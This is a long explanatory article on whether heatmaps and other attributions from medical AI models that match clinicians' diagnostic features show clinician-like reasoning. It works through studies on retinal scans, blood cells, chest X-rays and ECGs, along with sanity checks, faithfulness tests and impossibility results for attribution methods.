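# Does agreement between an AI's explanation and clinical features show that it reasons like a clinician?

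## What does it mean for an AI's explanation to agree with a doctor's?

Researchers who build AI systems for diagnosis usually train a neural network on thousands of labelled images, heart tracings or patient records. The network learns to output a diagnosis without hand-written rules. Researchers can measure how often it is right, but they cannot easily tell why it gave a particular answer, because the answer depends on millions of numerical weights. Explanation methods try to show why. The most common kind produces an attribution, which scores each part of the input (a pixel, a signal sample, a patient variable) for its share in the model's output. An attribution drawn over an image in colour is called a heatmap or saliency map. Researchers then compare the heatmap with clinical features, which are the findings that clinicians or guidelines name as grounds for a diagnosis. Where the two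 match, many researchers conclude that the model decides as a doctor does.

In *HyReti-Net*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify diseases such as diabetic macular edema from optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Its accuracy was about 99% on three public datasets. The team then ran Grad-CAM, which highlights in red the areas that most influenced the network's output, on sample images and saw red over the lesions. They concluded that the model's focus "aligned with the diagnostic process of ophthalmologists". Their evidence was three figures of example heatmaps. No ophthalmologist outlined the lesions, and the team reported no score for how much of the red fell on them.

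Okur, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Convolutional Networks for Automated Diagnosis*, similarly used Grad-CAM on photographs of dogs' retinas to confirm that their networks focused on clinically relevant regions and not on artifacts. They drew heatmaps only for correctly classified images, which left out the errors, where artifacts that mislead a network often show up.

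In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to sort pictures of single white blood cells into nine types and averaged the networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps. Three hematopathologists (doctors who diagnose blood disease from cells and tissue) rated 150 heatmaps, 50 each. For each heatmap, the rater pictured the regions they would use for the diagnosis and estimated how much the heatmap overlapped them. The raters placed 74.7% of the heatmaps in the top band, "strong agreement". Mehmood and colleagues state that agreement with experts cannot show that Grad-CAM reflects the network's internal decision process.

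That caution is right, but the 74.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters compared each heatmap with a region they pictured but didn't draw, and seeing red over a nucleus may well have led them to decide they would have looked there. Only one rater saw each image, so nobody knows whether another expert would have given the same estimate. The paper is also less cautious elsewhere, stating that the model's attention "closely aligned with expert reasoning" and treating the heatmaps as grounds for confidence that the model learned genuine features of the cells.

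### Where the scores come from

Several families of method produce attributions, and they measure different things.

The simplest attributions are gradients. For each pixel, software computes how fast the model's score for a diagnosis would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and pixels with steep gradients get high attributions. A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be close to zero in a region the model depends on heavily, because the score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients refines this method by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

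Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, or channels, each of which responds to some pattern that the network has learned. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the diagnosis score over each channel's grid, and that average becomes the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

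heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), with αₖ = the mean of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the grid

Here Aₖ is the grid of channel k, y is the score for the diagnosis, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is coarse. For a chest X-ray some 2,000 pixels wide, the grid may have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell spans about 140 pixels each way. The smooth blobs in published figures come from stretching that grid.

Occlusion is more direct. The experimenter covers one patch of the image, runs the model again, and records the drop in the score as that patch's attribution, then repeats this for the next patch. But the model wasn't trained on images with a grey square over a lung, so the score may change for that reason alone.

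Shapley values come from game theory, and researchers use them most with patient variables. A variable's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's output across every possible order of adding the variables. For example, a hypothetical model might output a 10% risk of heart disease with neither blood pressure nor cholesterol, 20% with blood pressure alone, 14% with cholesterol alone and 30% with both. Blood pressure adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after cholesterol, so its Shapley value is 13 points. Cholesterol's is 7. The two values add up to 20 points, the difference between the output with neither variable and the output with both.

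Attention maps come from transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image models. A transformer cuts an image into patches and computes weights that set how much each patch draws on every other. Averaging these weights gives a map with almost no extra computation. But the weights describe how one component of the network mixes information, and a patch can have a large weight and still hardly affect the diagnosis.

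The same model can get different agreement scores from different explanation methods. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) ran two relatives of Grad-CAM on a single lesion detector for synthetic mammograms. Heatmaps from Ablation CAM matched the lesions clearly better than those from Eigen CAM. An agreement score therefore describes the combination of model and method, not the model alone.

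### Measuring the match, and what chance would give

An attribution agrees with experts when it matches the clinical features they name. Researchers often call this agreement plausibility. For images, they usually compare the attribution with a mask, which is a region an expert has outlined.

To compute intersection over union (IoU), the researcher first turns the heatmap into a region by picking a threshold and keeping everything above it. IoU is the area that the region and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover together, so it runs from 0 to 1. A region ρ times as large as the mask scores at most 1/ρ, even if it contains the whole mask. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heatmaps into boxes and found that those from class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, had a median area 5.92 times that of the radiologist's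 box. A box of that size scores at most 0.17. Qiu also found that the choice of threshold and the rule for turning a heatmap into a box can each change a result by more than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

The pointing game records a hit if the heatmap's highest-valued pixel lies inside the mask, regardless of the size of the highlighted region. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit.

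Another measure is the share of all attribution that falls inside the mask. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) calls this "relevance mass accuracy", and *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) calls it "all saliency precision". The second paper also computes a stricter variant using only the highest-scoring pixels. A heatmap with strong attribution on the lesion and weak attribution everywhere else scores well on this variant but poorly on the full measure.

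All of these numbers are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If a method spread its attribution evenly over the image, the mask would hold the same share of the attribution as it covers of the image. Suppose a lesion mask covers 10% of an X-ray and holds 20% of the attribution. That is twice chance, and the average pixel inside the mask scores 2.25 times as high as the average pixel outside it. But 80% of the attribution still lies outside the lesion, which few readers would guess from a paper that accurately reported only the "twice chance" figure.

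In the white-blood-cell study, Mehmood and colleagues report that 95.1% of attribution fell within the outline of the cell. How far this exceeds chance depends on how much of the cropped picture the cell fills. If the cell fills 80%, the figure is about 1.2 times chance; if it fills 20%, it is nearly five times chance. They also report that 72% of attribution in lymphocytes fell on the nucleus, and they read this as a match with how experts identify lymphocytes. But the nucleus takes up most of a lymphocyte, so attribution spread evenly across the cell might give a similar figure.

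It also matters whether researchers said beforehand what would count as a match. Mehmood and colleagues report that 75% of attribution fell on the nucleus in lymphoblasts, the immature cells of one kind of leukemia, while 67% fell on the cytoplasm around the nucleus in myeloblasts, the immature cells of another kind. They count both results as agreement with diagnostic practice, even though they write in their introduction that such cells are distinguished by larger nuclei and finer chromatin, a material inside the nucleus. If both patterns count as agreement, it is hard to say what would have counted as disagreement.

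Even a proper area baseline can be too lenient. The heart sits in nearly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a map that always highlights that place will appear to locate an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) every time. Qiu tested for this by changing only the position of the model's own box. He shifted it, placed it at random, or centred it in the image, and used whichever control scored best for each finding. For cardiomegaly, the control scored a perfect 1.0, so a box in a fixed place solves the task. With cardiomegaly left out, the average accuracy for class activation mapping fell from 0.49 to 0.42. On CheXlocalize, a public set of X-rays with radiologists' outlines, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM each beat the control on two of eight findings. Three radiologists beat it on four to seven, so the test is hard but fair.

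### Heatmaps against radiologists

CheXlocalize came out of the best-known attempt to measure agreement at scale. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, Matthew Lungren of Stanford and Adriel Saporta of New York University led the study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarizes it for non-specialists. The team tested seven explanation methods on ten chest X-ray findings, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), lung lesions and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined every finding to provide the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings so that the heatmaps' scores could be compared with a human score.

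Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network did best overall but still fell well short of the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Performance was worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect when a coarse grid is stretched over a large image.

The radiologists did not match one another perfectly either; their highest average IoU on any finding was 0.72, for cardiomegaly. Whether the heatmaps score above or below a human expert can depend on the measure. They had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), but did not have a higher hit rate on any finding.

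The network detected support devices very accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the heatmap's peak landed on the device only 35.5% of the time. Either the network detected devices by some other cue, or it used the devices and Grad-CAM did not highlight them. The team acknowledged that their data could not separate these explanations, and that poor agreement may come from the model, the explanation method, or both.

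The benchmark is four years old, but Grad-CAM on newer models still falls short of radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates on 520 findings from the same source of X-rays. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark one point. On X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, the DenseNet's rate was 32.7%. Its best result was 96.4% for cardiomegaly at the hospital that supplied its training data, but Qiu's fixed box suggests that this may mean little.

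### Three steps from a match to a conclusion

The ambiguity that the CheXlocalize team described for poor agreement applies to good agreement too. A heatmap may sit on the lesion because the model used the lesion and the method reported it, or because the method tends to highlight that kind of region whatever the model did. To get from "the heatmap matches the clinical feature" to "the model reasons like a clinician", one needs three separate claims:

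1. The attribution reports what the model used.
2. The model used the clinical feature itself.
3. The model used that feature as clinicians do.

Suppose a heatmap highlights a pocket of fluid in the retina on an OCT scan from a patient with diabetic macular edema. Hiding the fluid might not change the model's answer. In that case the heatmap lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution identifies what the model's output depended on, and its match with the clinical feature reflects the method that produced the heatmap rather than how the model reached its answer.

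Suppose instead that the answer does depend on that patch of the image. A heatmap shows where the patch is, but not which of its properties the model uses. The fluid is dark, has an edge, and thickens the retina around it, and the patch may also carry some trace of the scanner that took the picture. Any of these could be the cue, meaning the property that the model uses to reach its decision. Some may be shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. An overlap score can't distinguish between cues in the same location.

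Suppose the model does rely on the fluid. An ophthalmologist will consider where the fluid lies in the retina, compare the scan with the previous one, and think about what else could have caused the leak. The model might add up dark pixels and compare the total with a cut-off. Both use the clinical feature, but it would be odd to say they follow the same diagnostic process.

The conclusion depends on all three steps. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. That figure is invented, and it is generous for most published models. The conclusion would then have a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Yang and colleagues take all three steps in one sentence, based on a few heatmaps.

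### How far a match should move belief

A match can still be evidence that the model uses clinical features without proving that it does. The standard measure of how strong this evidence is is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the model uses clinical features divided by the probability of a match if it does not. Multiplying the odds we gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds we should give it afterwards.

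Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of models that use the clinical features produce matching heatmaps, and so do 80% of models that don't. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A reader who was 50% confident that a model uses the features (odds of 1 to 1) should be about 53% confident after seeing a match (odds of 1.125 to 1). The match provides almost no evidence, even though 90% of models that use the features produce one. If only 10% of the other models produced a match, the ratio would be 9 and the same reader should end at 90%.

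The value of a matching heatmap as evidence therefore depends on how often models that do not use the clinical feature also produce one. This rate may be high, because some explanation methods produce anatomy-shaped maps with little regard to the model, and shortcuts can lie inside the expert's outline. Choosing examples by eye raises it further, because almost any model will produce a few convincing heatmaps if someone looks through enough of them. Estimating the rate requires counting matches among models known not to use the feature, which the retinal and blood-cell papers do not do.

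With the same invented figures, a mismatch is several times more informative than a match. A mismatch is half as likely for models that use clinical features (10%) as for those that do not (20%), so it lowers the reader's estimate that a model uses clinical features from 50% to 33%. The same pattern holds whenever nearly every model passes the test.

### The dispute over agreement as a criterion

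Lago and colleagues argue for scoring agreement. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but their views are their own and not its policy. They propose four criteria for the explanations that come with medical imaging devices: consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. Plausibility is tested second. They argue that an explanation that doesn't match what experts recognise may give a clinician no meaningful insight, however accurately it reflects the model. They insist on scoring plausibility and fidelity separately, and they set no pass mark for either because, they say, the right threshold depends on the task.

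Other papers give similar practical reasons for valuing plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility on its list because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that clinicians can use implausible explanations to catch a model's mistakes, which seems a better reason. If the heatmap for "tumour" highlights the patient's ear, the doctor has reason to discard the answer. This works only if the heatmap is faithful, so the 2022 paper treats faithfulness as a prerequisite.

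The objection predates most of the medical papers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), on language software, separates how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and warns that conflating them is dangerous. Its example is a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. The explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its answer. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, found that they often showed individual examples that looked reasonable but may have been cherry-picked. Yang and colleagues' three figures of heatmaps fit that description.

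*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies the logical fault in agreement measures, which is that they compare an explanation with prior human knowledge that is independent of the model. When a model works in a way no human would expect, a truthful explanation of it scores badly and a false but familiar one scores well. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) challenge the use of plausibility as a criterion for explainable AI (XAI). Their paper carries some weight because Jin's own guidelines, which Lago and colleagues took inspiration from, list plausibility among five criteria.

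The objectors are right that a radiologist's outline marks where the disease is and can't be used as an answer key for what a network did. Lago and colleagues accept this. They give the example of a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image, which would score low on plausibility but might correctly show what a flawed classifier used. Yet they want an explanation method to pass a plausibility test before anyone tests its fidelity, as a filter that saves effort. This order conflicts with their example, because a method that correctly revealed the classifier's flaw could fail the first test, giving its developer a reason to replace it with one that produces more plausible heatmaps.

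The practical argument still supports comparing an AI's explanation with a doctor's in a single case, if the explanation method is already known to be faithful and the aim is to find mismatches and investigate them. Agreement is a poor goal to maximise, because a developer who chooses methods for their agreement discards the mismatches that make the comparison useful.

The blood-cell study has a little data on whether clinicians catch errors this way. Its sample of 150 heatmaps included 15 for wrong predictions. Mehmood and colleagues report that the raters lowered their trust in nine of these and kept or raised it in the other six. But their overall tally contradicts this, since it has trust falling in only 1.3% of the 150 cases, which is two heatmaps. The experts caught either nine of the 15 errors or at most two, depending on which figure is right.

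## Can an explanation method produce the match by itself?

A doctor can catch a model's errors from its heatmaps only if the heatmaps depend on what the model learned. Some explanation methods produce heatmaps that mostly follow the shape of the input, so they can highlight a clinical feature regardless of what the model does. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, illustrate this. Cardiologists have guidelines on which part of the heartbeat to inspect for each condition, and some of those parts are tall while others are nearly flat.

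### Thirteen methods on four heart conditions

A heartbeat on an ECG starts with a small bump, the P wave. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike whose highest point is the R-peak, comes next, followed by the low ST segment and the rounded T wave. In right and left bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches one side of the heart late, which changes the shape of the QRS complex. Myocardial ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, raises or lowers the ST segment. Atrioventricular (AV) block lengthens the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex.

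In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of these four conditions on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings. The networks were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.93 and 0.99. Two cardiologists marked the guideline region for each condition on a standardised heartbeat. The team then ran 13 gradient-based explanation methods on recordings in which the network had correctly detected the condition. For each method, they computed coverage, the percentage of positive attribution that fell inside the guideline region.

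They also scored two maps that involve no model. One was random noise, and the other was the raw signal, with each sample's height used as its attribution. The table gives coverage for these two maps and six of the 13 methods.

| Map | AV block (PR interval) | Ischemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
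| Raw signal | 12.2% | 35.1% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Gradient × input | 56.9% | 47.7% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| LRP-ε | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 65.5% | 52.2% | 73.1% | 66.3% |
| LRP-ε/SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed into it. LRP-ε adds a small term, ε, to keep the divisions stable. For right bundle branch block, LRP-ε put 97.0% of its attribution on the region cardiologists inspect, so a paper about that condition alone could have reported near-perfect agreement. For ischemia, it put 4.6% on the ST segment, far less than random noise did.

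The guideline regions take up different shares of the heartbeat, so Gumpfer and colleagues rescale coverage against chance:

normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (1 − random coverage)

A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that all attribution lies in the region. LRP-ε scores (0.970 − 0.319) / (1 − 0.319) = 0.96 for right bundle branch block and −0.54 for ischemia. The lowest possible score for ischemia is −0.62, so LRP-ε placed almost no attribution on the ST segment. Nine of the 13 methods scored below chance on at least one condition.

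The raw signal, used as an explanation with no model involved, places 60.7% of its attribution inside the guideline region for right bundle branch block, compared with 31.9% for noise. It scores higher than three of the 13 explanation methods on this condition. Gumpfer and colleagues average the raw signal's normalised score over the four conditions, get 6.5%, and conclude that amplitude alone gives little agreement with guidelines. But its normalised score for right bundle branch block is 42%, and they themselves warn that averages can hide such differences between conditions.

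### Why tall waves get high attributions

Gradient × input multiplies each sample's gradient by the sample's height. Suppose a model for ischemia computes its output from two samples only:

output = 0.2 × (R-peak) + 1.0 × (ST sample)

In one patient, the R-peak is 1.5 and the ST sample is 0.1. Gradient × input gives the R-peak 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 and the ST sample 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10, so the R-peak gets three quarters of the attribution. But raising the ST sample by one unit changes the output by 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the R-peak, so the model is five times as sensitive to the ST sample.

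Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.30 is the R-peak's contribution compared with a flat line, a tracing with no heartbeat. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the sample changed. Integrated Gradients, starting from a flat line, also gives 0.30 and 0.10 for this model.

A cardiologist would compare the tracing with a healthy heartbeat. If a healthy heartbeat has the same R-peak of 1.5 and an ST sample of 0, the R-peak contributes nothing to the difference and the ST sample contributes all 0.10. Changing the reference reduces the R-peak's share of the attribution from three quarters to zero, although the model is the same.

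This arithmetic accounts for much of the pattern in the table. Across the four conditions, the average rank correlation between attribution and signal height was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for LRP-ε and 0.57 for gradient × input. These methods do well on bundle branch block because the guideline region happens to contain the tallest wave.

The SIGN methods replace the input's height with its sign, +1 or −1. In the two-sample model, this gives 0.2 for the R-peak and 1.0 for the ST sample. On the real ischemia network, LRP-ε/SIGN assigned 63.8% of its attribution to the ST segment, compared with 4.6% for LRP-ε. Gumpfer and colleagues correctly argue that this difference must come from the methods, since the model was the same. They also argue that methods which disagree about a fixed model cannot all track it equally well, but this holds only if the methods measure the same thing.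 In the two-sample model, gradient × input and gradient × SIGN rank the two samples differently, yet both describe the model exactly.

The scoring rule may also favour the SIGN methods. Ischemia can push the ST segment below the baseline. If a lower ST segment raises the model's output, the gradient there is negative, and the study discards negative attributions. Gradient × SIGN multiplies the gradient by the sample's sign, which is also negative below the baseline, so the attribution becomes positive and counts. This may partly explain why gradient × SIGN covers 52.2% of the ischemia region, compared with 32.8% for plain gradients.

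Gumpfer and colleagues say explicitly that they measured agreement, not faithfulness. They ran no test that altered the input or the network, and like the CheXlocalize team, they accept that a low score may come from either the model or the explanation method. They claim only that the ranking of methods on a fixed model is informative, but then recommend the SIGN methods, which they disclose that they invented, as more suitable for clinical use. The ranking can't support that recommendation, because a program that highlighted the guideline region on every tracing without running the model would rank first.

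The result also depends on the region's boundaries. When the team extended each edge by 20 of the heartbeat's 500 time steps, several methods that follow amplitude rose above chance on every condition, because the wider ST region included part of the QRS complex.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer until nothing learned remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original.

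Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the team scrambled the network. Maps from Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change however much of the network the team scrambled. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers. This is because both methods multiply by the input, which also favours the R-peak, and multiplying a strong shape by random numbers leaves it visible.

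In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive attribution to most of a handwritten digit, much as one would expect for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at each pixel depends on which units in the surrounding 3 × 3 patch are active. That pattern of activity stays the same across a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. Many lesions have edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector can highlight them even if the network is untrained.

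*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises serious objections to the test. It proved that pure noise gets close to the best possible score on a common measure of how much the maps change, so a method that produced only noise would pass easily. It also showed that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake in an image, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Guided Backprop, which fails the test, did better than plain gradients in occlusion experiments.

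The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the weights are randomised.

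There are good reasons not to rank explanation methods by how much their maps change when a network's layers are scrambled. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image network, and the maps from one LRP variant stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The method may ignore what those layers learned, or the earlier layers may already have determined which pixels could matter.

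But the objections give less reason to trust a match with clinical features. If a fully random network and a trained network both produce a map that highlights the lesion, the match is no evidence that training taught the network to use the lesion, even if the map is faithful to both networks. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 because a network that learned nothing would also have produced the match.

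Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what the output depends on. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the test to fully scrambled networks and found that gradient and Grad-CAM maps were among the most sensitive to the weights on convolutional networks, but noted that this does not make them faithful.

### The test on medical images

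*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and one for pneumonia. A method passed if scrambling the whole network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Guided Backprop passed on both, although it had failed in 2018.

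XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by highlighting whole regions, located disease best on both datasets but failed the scrambling test on both. *FedXCrop* (2026) found a similar combination in photographs of diseased apple leaves. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, pointed to lesions more often than Grad-CAM did. But after the experimenters scrambled the network's final classifier, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM.

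Arun and colleagues ran two further comparisons that are more relevant to agreement. First, they averaged all the expert outlines in the training and validation images into a single mask and used it as the map for every test X-ray. On pneumonia, this fixed mask scored 0.465 for locating disease (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect), better than every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. On pneumothorax, again only XRAI was significantly better than the mask. Like the fixed box that solved Qiu's cardiomegaly task, the mask contains no information about the individual patient or the model.

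Second, they measured how well each method located disease when the network had random weights. For pneumonia, training improved the scores of gradients, Grad-CAM, XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. It made no detectable difference for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop, and the two SmoothGrad methods scored better on the random network. For pneumothorax, training improved the scores of every method except the two SmoothGrad methods.

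The second comparison can contradict the scrambling test. On pneumonia, Guided Backprop's map changed enough to pass the scrambling test, but it matched the disease about as well without training. XRAI failed because its map changed too little, even though training improved its match. The score on a random network is the more useful control for judging a match, because it estimates how well an untrained model's map would match experts' judgments. It also takes little compute.

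Grad-CAM does better on these tests than most methods. It passed on both of Arun and colleagues' datasets, and the same group's earlier short paper on pneumonia, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), found it the most sensitive to scrambled weights and labels. So the input's shape alone probably does not explain a Grad-CAM match on a chest X-ray, though the usual position of the disease still might.

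Some medical papers now include the scrambling test. *LAYER* (2025), a study of which tissue layers a network uses to identify a form of low back pain, replaced the trained weights with random ones and reported a significant drop in the average size of the attributions. It cited this as confirmation that the explanations came from learned weights. But a random network could produce smaller attributions everywhere and leave the ranking of the tissue layers unchanged. The study draws its conclusions from the ranking, so it should have compared the rankings from the trained and random networks.

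### What Shapley values and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

Without further assumptions about the model, two of the most popular explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (the standard software method for Shapley values), cannot be guaranteed to show reliably what a model depends on. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, as both of these are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output on a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function.

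Two models can give a patient the same attribution even though they respond in opposite ways to a change in the patient's test value. Suppose each model's only variable is a blood test, scaled so that the reference patient has a value of 0 and the current patient a value of 1. In model A, the risk score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the test value goes from 0 to 1, and keeps rising. In model B, the score climbs from 0 to 1.5 at a test value of 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at the current patient's value and continuing down. Because the test is the only variable, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference in score between the two patients, which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in the test value would raise the current patient's risk score under model A and lower it under model B.

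Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any local behaviour a user might want to check, provided the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The user has two ways to be right: saying that the model depends on the feature when it does (sensitivity), and saying that it does not when it doesn't (specificity). For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

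specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each is the worst case over the models in question. A coin toss achieves the same. A large attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that the output would respond to a change in the feature, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that it wouldn't.

The theorem leaves open whether attribution methods work better on trained networks than on models built to defeat them, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three non-medical image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is weaker evidence against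 using these methods in medicine than it sounds, because the team treated single pixels as features and a clinical feature usually covers many.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most methods recover the model's behaviour correctly, or to Grad-CAM, whose values do not add up to a difference in output. Plain gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

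Scoring pixels or samples individually causes problems even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid it. Groups are also useful for ECGs because the slope of an ST segment is a relation between samples, which Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge a score for each sample cannot represent.

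Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly by changing the feature, running the model again and recording whether the output changes. With enough runs, this is guaranteed to work for models whose output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, the feature is a ten-pixel watermark. If a 5% change in the watermark changes the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

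## Does hiding the highlighted region change the answer?

The easiest way to change a feature in an image is to hide it. Running the model again after this intervention shows whether the output depends on the hidden part. If hiding the highlighted region changes neither the answer nor the model's confidence, the heatmap is probably unfaithful.

### How the tests work

Occlusion can test other explanation methods. The experimenter covers one patch of the image at a time, records how much the model's score changes, and checks whether the patches that change the score most also rank high on the other method's heatmap.

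A deletion test covers an image patch by patch, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The usual score is the area under the confidence curve, so a good heatmap scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

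Suppose an image has four patches and the model is 90% confident in its answer. Covering the patches in the heatmap's order brings confidence down to 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which gives an area under the confidence curve of 0.275. Covering them in the opposite order gives 90%, 80%, 70% and 10%, for an area of 0.725. Confidence falls in any order once enough of the image is covered, so researchers compare the heatmap's area with the area for a random order.

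Covering patches one at a time can miss a feature the model depends on entirely. Suppose fluid fills 12 patches, and the model answers "yes" whenever at least four of them are visible. Covering any single patch doesn't change the answer, so all 12 score zero. A deletion test that covered the fluid first would change the answer at the ninth patch, when only three remained visible. Deletion can have a milder form of this problem. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studied satellite images, notes that removing the most relevant pixels first may hardly change the output when large regions carry similar information.

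### An audit of chest X-ray models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports an occlusion test on vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. The test covered the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, and Google's medical model MedGemma-4B, both in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions. The models answered yes/no questions about X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists drew boxes around the findings.

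For each question, the team recorded the model's margin, which is its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". They covered each of the image's 256 patches with grey, one at a time, reran the model and recorded how much the margin changed. The heatmap was the model's attention to each patch at the end of the question, averaged over its middle layers. They compared the heatmap with the map of margin changes by Spearman rank correlation, which is +1 if both rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They also measured how much of each map fell inside the radiologist's box.

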